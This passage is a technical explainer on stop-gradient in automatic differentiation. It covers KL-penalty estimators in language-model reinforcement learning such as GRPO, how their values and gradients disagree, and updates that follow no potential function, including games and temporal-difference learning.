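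One test case is a network queue with 25 routers, where the goal is to differentiate the expected queue length after 50 arrivals and departures with respect to the arrival rate. A more thorough inference algorithm reduced the variance, adjusted for running time, by a factor of up to 16. In examples from finance and systems biology, new estimators improved on existing ones by factors of up to 370. ADEV requires a proof for each new sampling operation, whereas GradInf can take many of its improvements from existing inference methods.

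Each of these systems starts from a target defined without stop-gradient, either the derivative of an expected value or, for the particle filter, the gradient of a log-probability. This can give stop-gradient a rigorous role, because one can prove whether estimates computed with it are correct for that target. If the estimates are unbiased, gradient descent follows the gradient of the expected loss, apart from noise, so it is also clear what training optimises. A temporal-difference update has no such target, so it cannot be proved correct in this way.

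## KL penalties in language-model training whose value is right and whose gradient is wrong

Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The penalty is an expected value, which programs can estimate correctly from text the model samples. Many programs then differentiate that estimate as if it were an ordinary loss. Because autodiff ignores the sampling, the result can be the gradient of a different penalty, or can average to zero.

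### The penalty and its estimators

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution π that it computes from the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a reward R, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Too much of this can spoil the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives nonsensical text as the typical symptom. The most popular remedy, it reports, is a penalty on the distance between π and a fixed reference model π_ref, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then aims to maximise

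E[R] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over outcomes x drawn from π. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This version, which averages over the trained model's own samples, is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref(x)/π(x)) over samples from the reference, and is generally a different number.

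There are far too many possible responses to compute the reverse KL exactly, so programs estimate it from the responses they have sampled. John Schulman described three estimators in a blog post. With u = π_ref(x)/π(x), they are:

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 is the reverse KL by definition. The average of k3 is also the reverse KL, because its extra term, u − 1, averages 0: the average of u is the sum of π·(π_ref/π) over all outcomes, which is the sum of π_ref, or 1. The average of k2 is close to the reverse KL only when the two models are similar.

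Suppose that a model gives heads with probability 0.8 and the reference gives heads with probability 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.193.

| Value | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

A single k1 estimate can be negative, although the KL never is. The k3 estimate is never negative and usually varies less. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) cites both properties as helping to stabilise training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is widely used to train models to reason, and its standard form adds k3 to the loss.

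### Differentiating the estimates

The gradient of the average of an estimate k has two parts, E[∇k] and E[k·∇log π], as in the score-function formula. Autodiff returns only ∇k. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what this gives for each estimator when the samples come from the current π. (They use "reverse KL" for what is here the forward KL.)

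- The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages 0. The reference model has dropped out completely, because log π_ref is a constant.
- The gradient of k2 is log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, whose average is the gradient of the reverse KL. To check, apply the product rule to the sum of π·log(π/π_ref). It gives this average plus the sum of ∇π, which is 0.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − u)·∇log π. The 1 contributes nothing on average. Multiplying by u = π_ref/π turns an average over π into an average over π_ref, which leaves the average of −∇log π over the reference's samples. That is the gradient of the forward KL.

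In the coin example, the derivative of log π with respect to the probability of heads is 1/0.8 = 1.25 on heads and −1/0.2 = −5 on tails. The true derivative of the reverse KL is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.386.

| Derivative | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.25 | −5 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.588 | 4.581 | 1.386 |
| k3 | 0.469 | 7.5 | 1.875 |

Of these estimators, only k2 has the right gradient, and it is also the only one with the wrong value. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, draws the same contrast between k2 and k3.

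Tang and Munos stress that k3 restrains the model by accident, because its whole effect comes from the term u − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ keeps the average value correct but makes the average gradient λ times that of the forward KL. Setting λ = 0 gives k1 and removes the penalty's average effect.

Both directions of KL are lowest at π = π_ref, so the difference matters only when a reward moves the optimum away from π_ref. Under the reverse KL, the best policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). Under the forward KL, it is β·π_ref/(λ − R), where λ is now the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take a fair coin as the reference, a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and β = 0.1. The probability of tails is 0.0045% at the reverse-KL optimum and 4.75% at the forward-KL optimum, about a thousand times as high.

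### Moving the estimate into the reward

A program can instead subtract β·sg(k) from the reward. The estimate is then just a number that multiplies ∇log π, so the penalty contributes k·∇log π, the part that differentiating k leaves out. These are the average derivatives for the coin:

| | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| k2 | 1.386 | −0.309 | 1.077 |
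| k3 | 1.875 | −0.489 | 1.386 |

Putting the penalty in the reward gives the entire gradient for k1 but a derivative with the wrong sign for k3. Gradient descent on the k3 penalty would raise the probability of heads above 0.8, further from the reference's 0.5.

The reason is that k3 is never negative, which makes it a good measurement but a bad reward. Tails is too rare compared with the reference, so a correct penalty has to make it more likely, and k1 does so with its value of −0.916. But k3 is 0.584 for tails and only 0.095 for heads, so using it as the penalty makes tails even rarer.

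Using an estimate in both places gives the gradient of its average value. This gradient is correct for k1 and k3, whose average is the reverse KL, but wrong for k2.

### Corrected losses

The ratio π/sg(π), which DiCE also uses, puts both parts into a single loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) multiplies k3 by this ratio and also proposes a simpler version, (π/sg(π))·sg(k1). Both losses have the right value and gradient on average.

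The gradient of the corrected k3 on each sample is (k3 + 1 − u)·∇log π, which simplifies to −log u·∇log π. This equals the gradient from k2 in the loss or k1 in the reward on every sample, not just on average. The lower variance of k3 therefore improves the reported KL estimate but not the corrected gradient.

Programs often sample a large batch of responses and then make several updates with it. By the later updates, π has drifted from π_old, the model that generated the responses. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes multiplying k3 by π/π_old, which corrects for this drift and also supplies the missing part of the gradient.

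According to the report, the uncorrected k3 makes training unstable, especially on tokens that are much less likely under π than under π_ref. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight on a token's ∇log π in the GRPO update as A + β(u − 1). Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than others to the same prompt. If the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the model gives it 0.0001, then u = 1,000. With β = 0.001, the penalty adds about 1 to the weight, so it pushes the token's probability up about as hard as an advantage of 1 would. A penalty with the reverse-KL gradient would add β·log u, about 0.007.

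Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, derive losses for samples from π_old, here with π_old as the reference too. With ρ = π/π_old, the losses to average over those samples are:

- Reverse KL: −ρR + β(ρ log ρ − ρ)
- Forward KL: −ρR + β(ρ − log ρ − 1)

These losses need no stop-gradient, because π_old is a recorded number and they depend on the parameters only through ρ. For the coin, with π_old = 0.5 and π = 0.8, the two penalty terms have average derivatives of 1.386 and 1.875, which are the correct values. Zhang and colleagues also give equivalent losses that use stop-gradient, and prove that the gradients match.

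Their full method beat DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics. Their method also clips the ratio ρ and periodically replaces the reference model, so the gain does not measure the effect of the corrected penalty alone.

Some later systems choose a loss for its gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, use k2 for the reverse KL and u − log u, which is k3 plus a constant, for the forward KL. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts k2 both for its gradient and because it contains no exponential. The paper estimates the KL for a whole response at once, so u is the exponential of a difference in log-likelihoods and can become enormous for long responses.

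### What the wrong gradient does in training

Tang and Munos compared estimators in two settings with Llama 3 models. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, starting from the reference model. The model stayed close to the reference, and k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. This is expected, because the two directions of KL are nearly equal near π_ref.

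In the second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the reverse KL between them. The models started far apart. The correct gradient lowered the KL steadily, while k3 in the loss lowered it only a little. Success was measured by the reverse KL itself, so this experiment confirms that k3 in the loss fails to optimise the intended objective but gives little evidence about which model is more useful.

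Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) measured usefulness more directly in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions, with fresh samples for every update and β between 0.05 and 1.

| Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
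| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

On average, putting k1 in the loss has the same effect as having no penalty. But its gradient on each sample is β·∇log π, which adds noise that grows with β and remains even when π equals π_ref. The gradients of k2 and k3 are zero in that case, because u is 1 on every sample.

Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward produced more accurate models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

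The two setups in this comparison differ in more than the direction of the KL. Putting k1 in the reward penalizes each token for its own KL and that of the tokens after it, while putting k3 in the loss penalizes it only for its own. The penalties may also differ in strength at the same β, and accuracy fell as β rose.

Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. Using k3 in the reward alone had caused collapse, but adding it to the loss supplies the other half of the gradient. At β = 0.1, the resulting model beat the one with k3 in the loss alone, and it did best of all on the science questions.

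When sampling and training run in parallel, the responses come from an outdated model and all four settings are biased. In these experiments, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty, and k1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model.

### Reasons to keep a biased penalty

The simplest defence of using k3 in the loss is that forward KL is itself a reasonable penalty. It rises steeply when the model almost stops producing something that the reference produces, so it tends to preserve variety. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses training with both forward KL and reverse KL. Zhang and Ba found that forward KL generally worked better than reverse KL unless they added another term to keep the model's choices varied. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, and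 it averaged 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL.

Tang and Munos reply that the k3 penalty is a bug rather than a deliberate design, and for responses longer than one token it isn't quite the forward KL. The forward KL between whole responses requires text sampled from π_ref, but the k3 loss compares the two models' next-token probabilities on text sampled from π. Its gradient omits the parameters' effect on that text, so it is a semi-gradient.

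Zhang and Ba's experiments include another biased gradient that turned out to be useful. Their estimator computes the KL exactly for the k most likely tokens and uses one sampled token for all the rest. A straightforward version has the right value, but its reverse-KL gradient contains an extra term, the gradient of the total probability of those k tokens. They remove it by subtracting

Δ = the sum of π − sg(π) over the k tokens,

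which always has value 0. They then tried adding Δ back as a deliberate regulariser, which moves probability from the likeliest tokens to the others. The average score with reverse KL rose from 36.4% to 42.5%. A wrong gradient can therefore improve a model, but it helps to know which extra objective it adds.

### Later tokens and normalised rewards

An early token affects the text that follows, so it changes the KL at every later position. The full reverse-KL gradient weights a token's ∇log π by the sum of log(π/π_ref) from that token to the end of the response. A loss that treats each token separately keeps only the first term of that sum, even if it uses k2 or a corrected k3. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including the later terms lowered the KL faster.

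Zhang and Ba recommend leaving those terms out. They argue that when responses are long and rewards are reliable, penalising a token for everything that follows it does not help. On the search task, WARP, a method that penalises whole responses, averaged 10.6%, against 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP differs from GRPO in more than one way, so this is weak evidence about the later terms alone.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, keep the later terms but object to putting them in GRPO's reward. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If each response is either right or wrong, and is right with probability p, the average update is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) rather than p. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward before this normalisation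 changes the mean and the standard deviation, and therefore the objective.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that four responses are all correct and receive KL penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Normalisation turns these into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Making β a hundred times smaller would leave the advantages almost unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Yao and colleagues instead compute the advantage from the original rewards and then subtract the KL terms for each token. In their main large-model experiment, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, compared with the usual penalties in the loss.

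Their objection means that putting k1 in the reward is safe only for some ways of computing the advantage. It does not contradict the results of Shah and colleagues, whose experiments with fresh samples used a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation.

### A loss that reads zero

The main part of the GRPO loss, the policy loss, also has a value that doesn't match its gradient. Ignoring clipping, which has no effect on the first update, this loss is the average of −(π/π_old)·A. On that update π_old equals π, so the ratio behaves like π/sg(π), with value 1 and gradient ∇log π. The program therefore prints minus the average advantage, which is 0 however good or bad the model is, because the advantages in each group are centred.

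The gradient is the average of −A·∇log π, which is generally not 0. Suppose the coin model with p = 0.8 produces one heads, with reward 1, and one tails, with reward 0, so the advantages are 1 and −1. The loss is −½(1 − 1) = 0, but its derivative with respect to p is −½(1.25 + 5) = −3.125, so gradient descent makes heads more likely.

The cancellation is exact if every response counts equally. If the program averages over tokens instead, longer responses count for more and the printed loss can differ from 0.

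The training library TRL makes one update per batch by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, so its users see this regularly. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, someone asks whether such a model is learning at all. The reply points out that the final KL of about 0.00055, times a β of 0.04, nearly equals the reported loss of 0.00002. The gradient norm stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12. The printed loss was just the KL penalty, which starts at 0 and can grow as the model learns, so a rising loss need not be a bad sign.

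### What training libraries do

TRL now sets β = 0 by default, which removes the KL term. Hugging Face cites several studies that found the term inessential for GRPO. Zhao and colleagues explain that this may be because the penalty originally kept models close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model was reliable, and a program that checks answers has no such limits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Zhang and Ba, however, found that a small penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

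For those who do want the penalty, TRL's *Paper Index* lists the option `use_bias_correction_kl=True`, which applies DeepSeek's correction. According to the documentation of verl, another widely used library, GRPO users should turn on the KL loss, which turns off the penalty in the reward. They can then choose k1, k2, k3 or a full calculation. nano-verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a copy of later verl documentation, adds "k1+" and "k3+", which have the values of k1 and k3 but the gradient of k2. One can write "k3+" as k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3), the same construction as straight-through rounding.

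Shah and colleagues list the settings in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL that put k1 in the reward. A fourth library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed its KL loss altogether.

Corrected gradients are available, but users often have to enable them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical failures in this kind of training, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still puts k3 in the loss. It advises putting k1 in the reward until libraries adopt the correction, and describes this as equivalent to putting k2 in the loss. The two are equivalent for a single token but not for a whole response, where k1 in the reward also penalizes each token for the KL of later tokens. The guide also recommends recording the estimator and its placement with every training run, since the name "GRPO" does not determine either.

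## Training updates that are the gradient of no function

For a single token, a k3 penalty in the loss has the wrong gradient, but it is still the gradient of a function, the forward KL. With two or more parameters, stop-gradient (sg) can also produce updates that are not the gradient of any function. These updates sometimes converge to something useful, but they can also circle forever or diverge, and the printed loss may not show this.

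### The symmetry test

An update field F assigns to each parameter vector w the vector F(w) that the software returns, with entries F₁, …, F_d. If F is the gradient of a smooth function φ, then F_i = ∂φ/∂w_i. The order of two partial derivatives does not matter for a smooth function, so

∂F_i/∂w_j = ∂F_j/∂w_i for every i and j.

The matrix of these derivatives, the Jacobian of F, must therefore be symmetric. If it is asymmetric at a point, F has no potential on any region around that point.

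The converse also holds. If the Jacobian of a smooth field is symmetric everywhere in the parameter space, then

φ(w) = ∫₀¹ F(sw)·w ds

is a potential. The integral adds up the field along the straight line from the origin to w. To check the formula, differentiate it with respect to w_j. Symmetry turns the integrand into the derivative of s·F_j(sw) with respect to s, so the integral equals F_j(w). Shen and colleagues cite the corresponding result for functionals. A hole in the domain can break the converse. The field (−b, a)/(a² + b²) has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined, but adding it up around a circle gives 2π, and a gradient would give 0.

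A loss with stop-gradients can be written as O(θ, θ′), where θ′ is a copy of θ that autodiff treats as constant. The Jacobian of the autodiff gradient is then the sum of two matrices. The matrix of second derivatives in θ is always symmetric, so any asymmetry comes from the matrix of mixed derivatives, taken once in θ and once in θ′. For a·sg(b), the autodiff gradient is (b, 0), whose cross derivatives are 1 and 0, so it is not the gradient of any function. For a·sg(b) + b·sg(a), the autodiff gradient is (b, a), which is the gradient of ab.

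BYOL learns image features without labels, and its inventors suspected that its updates did not descend any loss. In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) used the test to prove this for BYOL and a simpler relative, SimSiam. Both methods encode two views of the same image, such as two crops, and train a second network, the predictor, to map one encoding to the other. SimSiam puts a stop-gradient around the target encoding, and BYOL computes the target with a slowly moving average of the encoder. The proof assumes squared error and smooth networks whose last layer is linear. The result holds "in general", so special datasets may be exceptions.

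The smallest linear case shows the asymmetry. Let the encoder multiply its input by a and the predictor multiply the result by b, so the loss is the average of ½(bax − sg(ay))² over pairs of views x and y. Let ρ be the average of x² and τ the average of xy. The autodiff gradient with respect to (a, b) is then (ρab² − τab, ρa²b − τa²). Its cross derivatives are 2ρab − τa and 2ρab − 2τa, which differ by τa.

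Ponce and colleagues also trained video models for 300,000 steps. The original objective reached its lowest value early and the parameters kept changing throughout training, though accuracy on action recognition rose at first. The continued change is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary noisy gradient descent would not settle either at the constant learning rate they used.

### Any smooth update has a stop-gradient expression

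*Smooth markets* proves that every smooth vector field is the autodiff gradient of some expression with stop-gradients. The construction uses one term per coordinate. For each i, define

f_i(w) = ∫ F_i(w₁, …, x, …, w_d) dx, with x in place of w_i and running from 0 to w_i.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the derivative of f_i with respect to w_i is F_i. Its derivatives with respect to the other coordinates could be anything, so the construction stops them:

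g(w) = Σ f_i(w_i, sg(all the other coordinates)).

The i-th term now contributes F_i to the i-th entry of the gradient and nothing to the other entries. The shorter expression Σ w_i·sg(F_i(w)) has the same autodiff gradient and needs no integral, but its nested second derivatives are all 0.

The loss value can also be chosen freely. For any function c, the expression g − sg(g) + sg(c) has value c(w) and autodiff gradient F(w). A program can therefore report any smooth function of the parameters as its loss while its updates follow any smooth field, including one that produces chaotic paths. Establishing what training optimises, or whether it optimises anything, requires an argument about the particular expression, because the fact that a program differentiates something called a loss is not evidence of either.

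### An update that circles

The expression

a·sg(b) − b·sg(a)

always has value 0. Its autodiff gradient is (b, −a), with cross derivatives 1 and −1, so no function has this gradient.

Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps moves a at rate −b and b at rate a. The squared distance from the origin, a² + b², changes at rate 2a·(−b) + 2b·a = 0, so the parameters circle the origin forever. No function can keep decreasing along this path, because the path returns to its starting point.

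With a step size η, each update replaces (a, b) with (a − ηb, b + ηa). The new squared distance is

(a − ηb)² + (b + ηa)² = (1 + η²)(a² + b²),

because the cross terms cancel. The parameters therefore spiral outwards for every positive η. At η = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. At η = 0.01, it takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%. Smaller steps slow the divergence but cannot prevent it. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) gives the corresponding growth factor for larger systems of this type, 1 + η²σ², where σ measures the strongest coupling between the two sets of parameters.

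Updating the parameters one after the other changes the outcome. If the program replaces a with a − ηb and then uses the new a to update b, the quantity a² − ηab + b² stays constant. For η below 2, the parameters therefore stay on an ellipse. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that the parameters remain bounded under these alternating updates but do not converge. The running average of the parameters does approach the origin.

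The printed GRPO loss can also be zero while the model changes, but the GRPO update follows a meaningful objective, whereas this one makes no progress toward any objective. The printed loss alone doesn't show which case applies.

### Changing one learning rate

Optimisers such as Adam give each parameter its own learning rate, based on the sizes of its recent gradients. For a true gradient, such rescaling is mostly harmless. If the rates are η₁, …, η_d, all positive, the dot product of the rescaled gradient with the original is

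Σ η_i·(∂f/∂w_i)²,

which is positive wherever the gradient is not zero. Small enough steps therefore still lower f. The rescaled field itself may fail the symmetry test. With rates 1 and ⅛, for example, the gradient of ab becomes (b, a/8), with cross derivatives 1 and ⅛. But f still falls, and one can use it to track progress. If the original field has no potential, there is no f to put into this argument.

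*Smooth markets* illustrates the danger with an example it calls "half a game". Written as a loss to minimise, it is

½ε(a² + b²) − a·sg(b),

where ε is small. The autodiff gradient is (εa − b, εb). The parameter b ignores a and shrinks to 0, and a then follows. In a simulation with small gradient noise, training converged when both parameters had the same learning rate. Cutting b's rate by a factor of eight made it unstable. The parameter a still moved towards 0, but it was so sensitive to noise that it did not stay there for long.

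For any fixed b, the update pulls a towards b/ε, so a small disturbance in b becomes a large target for a. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a disturbance moves b from 0 to 1. With equal learning rates and very small steps, a peaks at about 3.7. If b's learning rate is cut to one eighth, b decays more slowly and a peaks at about 7.4. This comparison assumes that the disturbance is the same size in both cases. If the learning rate also scales down the noise in b, the cut instead reduces the fluctuations in a in this linear model.

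Other expressions become unstable without any noise. The loss

b² − ½a² + 2a·sg(b) − 2b·sg(a)

has autodiff gradient (2b − a, 2b − 2a). With both learning rates at 0.1, the parameters spiral in to the origin. With b's rate cut to 0.0125, they spiral out. The update for a pushes it away from 0, and only a fast enough b can bring it back. A true gradient cannot behave this way, because a minimum of f attracts at every choice of sufficiently small positive rates.

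A reinforcement-learning shortcut shows that failing the symmetry test need not be harmful. Many methods discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. The gradient of the discounted total also multiplies each decision's contribution by γᵗ, but most implementations omit this outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update is in general the gradient of no function. In their example, the model makes two decisions and receives a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. The probabilities of getting them right are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂), where σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The update is

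(γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)),

whose cross derivatives differ by a factor of γ. But this is simply the gradient of the success probability, σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), with the first learning rate multiplied by γ. Small steps still make success more likely.

An update that passes the test can still lead to a bad policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, one parameter controls the probability p of choosing a certain action in every state, and γ = 0. The expected update is −2p(1 − p), which is the gradient of −2p with respect to that parameter, so a potential exists, as it always does with a single parameter. Training drives p towards 0. The discounted return is 2p − 1 and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99, so the model approaches the worst possible policy by either measure.

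The test therefore determines whether a potential exists, but not whether training converges. Temporal-difference learning and the flow-map losses of Shen and colleagues, for example, fail the test but have convergence proofs under suitable conditions.

### Players and equilibria

The construction in *Smooth markets* also suggests interpreting an update with no potential as a game in which each term f_i(w_i, sg(the others)) is one player's loss. Player i controls only w_i and lowers its own loss while treating the other parameters as fixed. A player can also control a block of parameters, such as one of the two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN). Running autodiff on the sum of these terms gives every player's gradient at once.

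In the circling example, player 1 controls a and has loss ab, and player 2 controls b and has loss −ab. The printed loss is their sum, so it is always 0. Each player's update would lower that player's own loss if the other player's variable stayed fixed.

The counterpart of a minimum is a Nash equilibrium, a point where no player can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. Neural networks usually allow only a local version, which considers small changes. At a local Nash equilibrium every player's gradient is zero, so the update stops there. But descent may not reach such a point, and it may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. In all the following examples, the update is zero at the origin:

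| Loss | Autodiff gradient | Potential | Nash equilibrium at the origin? | Descent with small, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·sg(b) − b·sg(a) | (b, −a) | None | Yes | Spirals out |
| a·sg(b) + b·sg(a) | (b, a) | ab | Yes | Diverges from almost every start |
| ½ε(a² + b²) − a·sg(b) | (εa − b, εb) | None | Yes | Converges |
| b² − ½a² + 2a·sg(b) − 2b·sg(a) | (2b − a, 2b − 2a) | None | No | Converges |

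The second row comes from *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019). Both players have the loss ab, and neither can lower it alone from the origin, but moving a up and b down lowers it for both. In the last row, player 1's loss is −½a² + 2ab, and with b held at 0, the fixed point is a maximum of that loss. Descent converges there only because player 2 responds quickly enough. Letcher and colleagues therefore look for stable fixed points instead of Nash equilibria. They call a fixed point stable if the Jacobian J there is invertible and v·Jv ≥ 0 for every vector v. The fixed point in the circling example is stable by this definition, although descent with finite steps moves away from it.

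*Smooth markets* uses the stricter condition v·Jv > 0 for every nonzero v, and identifies a class of games in which this condition has a simple meaning. In these games, each player's loss is a term in its own parameters plus interactions with other players, and in every interaction one player's gain is the other's loss. Stable fixed points are then the same as local Nash equilibria, defined strictly so that any small change by one player raises its loss. With infinitesimal steps, a stable fixed point also attracts nearby parameters for any positive learning rates. Adding b·sg(a) to "half a game" puts it in this class, and in the paper's simulation the eightfold cut then made no significant difference. The last row of the table is also in the class, but the strict condition fails at its origin, so the guarantee does not apply.

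A game can have a potential even if its players have opposite losses. Suppose player 1 chooses a to minimize a² + b², and player 2 chooses b to minimize −(a² + b²). The update field is (2a, −2b), which is the gradient of a² − b². Whether a potential exists depends on whether the cross derivatives of the update field match, and here both are zero.

If the frozen and live copies are the same parameters, a different division into players is more natural. One player chooses the live copy θ to minimise O(θ, θ′), and the other always sets the frozen copy θ′ equal to θ. An equilibrium is a θ that is the best response to itself. It need not minimise the loss O(θ, θ), because lowering it might require changing both copies together.

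Letcher and colleagues also propose a correction for the circling. They split the Jacobian into a symmetric part S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(J − Jᵀ), and add λAᵀF to the update field F, with a chosen strength λ. If a potential exists, A is 0 and nothing changes. In the circling example, the adjusted field is (b + λa, −a + λb), and subtracting it at each step also pulls the point inward. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The adjustment requires about two extra backward passes. In a test of a GAN learning a pattern of 16 clusters, ordinary simultaneous descent failed completely and the adjusted version converged quickly.

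*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) points out that S and A depend on the choice of coordinates, and that an update field is not, in general, the sum of a field with a symmetric Jacobian and one with an antisymmetric Jacobian. So the split does not divide the training itself into a part that descends a function and a part that circles.

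## What a model trained on its own outputs converges to

Many losses with a stop-gradient (sg) train a model f to match a target T[f] that the program computes from f itself. With squared error, the loss is the average of

½‖f(x) − sg(T[f](x))‖².

This differs from ordinary regression only in that the target depends on f. The target therefore changes whenever the model does, and the update is often not the gradient of any function. For losses of this form, finding where the update is zero is fairly easy, but proving that training converges to such a point is much harder.

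### Where the update is zero

The stopgrad regression principle of Shen and colleagues covers targets T[f, y] that also depend on a label y, meaning any random data that comes with the input x. The update is zero if and only if

f(x) = T[f, E[y|x]](x)

for every x that training covers. The model must equal its own target, with the label replaced by its average for that input. The principle has four conditions:

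- The model appears exactly once outside the stop-gradient.
- The target is affine in the label, meaning a term without y plus a term linear in y. Both terms can depend on f.
- The training inputs reach every part of an open region, the loss is finite, and the averaged target is continuous in x.
- The model can change its output near any one input without changing it elsewhere.

The proof uses the two-copy definition of stop-gradient, so it perturbs only the live f, by εh. The loss then changes by

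ε·E[(f − T[f, y])·h] + ½ε²·E‖h‖².

Dividing by ε and letting it shrink leaves the first average. Since f and h depend only on x, one can average over the labels for each x first. The target is affine in y, so its average is the target at the average label. (This would fail for a target containing y², because the average of y² is not the square of the average.) The semi-gradient is therefore

g(x) = f(x) − T[f, E[y|x]](x).

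If g is zero everywhere, the update is zero too. If g is nonzero at some point, it points in roughly the same direction nearby because it is continuous. For an h that points the same way in that small region and is zero elsewhere, the average of g·h is positive, so the update is not zero.

A full step along −g replaces f with T[f], so training is a slowed-down version of fixed-point iteration, which solves f = T[f] by applying T repeatedly.

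Shen and colleagues also split the loss value into ½E‖g‖² and a noise floor, which is half the variance that random labels add to the gap between model and target. A lower loss means a better match between the two if the floor is the same for every f, but if the floor depends on f, the loss can also fall because the model's own target becomes less noisy.

### Temporal-difference learning

In temporal-difference learning, the target for the estimate V(s) is r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The label is the reward together with the next state. The principle gives

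V(s) = E[r + γV(s′) | s],

which is the Bellman equation. Applying its right-hand side to two bounded value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of γ. For γ below 1 there is therefore only one bounded solution, the true expected discounted reward. The principle also covers Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and uses the best next action in its target.

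The noise floor here depends on the model because the randomness of s′ enters through V(s′). Suppose a game starts in state A, moves to B or C with equal probability, and then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0, and the expected stop-gradient update is zero at these values.

Without the stop-gradient, gradient descent minimises the average squared gap over sampled transitions. The minimum is at ½ for A, ¾ for B and ¼ for C, although B always leads to a reward of 1. Moving the values of B and C closer together makes the target for A less noisy. This lowers the total squared gap per game from ¼ at the true values to ⅛.

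A correct full gradient would be the gradient of the squared average gap, not of the average squared gap. It is a product of two averages over the next state, so estimating it without bias requires two independent samples of that state for every update. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) call it infeasible for this reason in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*.

### Moving away from the right answer

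A correct fixed point is no use if training moves away from it. Suppose that state 1 always leads to state 2, there are no rewards, and the model's estimates are θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. The true values are 0, so θ = 0 is exactly right. If the program updates only on the transition from state 1, the loss is

½(θ − sg(2γθ))².

At γ = 0.9 the gap is θ − 1.8θ = −0.8θ, which is also the autodiff gradient. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 1.08. Without the stop-gradient, autodiff returns the full gradient, 0.64θ, and each update multiplies θ by 0.936.

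| Updates | θ, stop-gradient | Loss | θ, full gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
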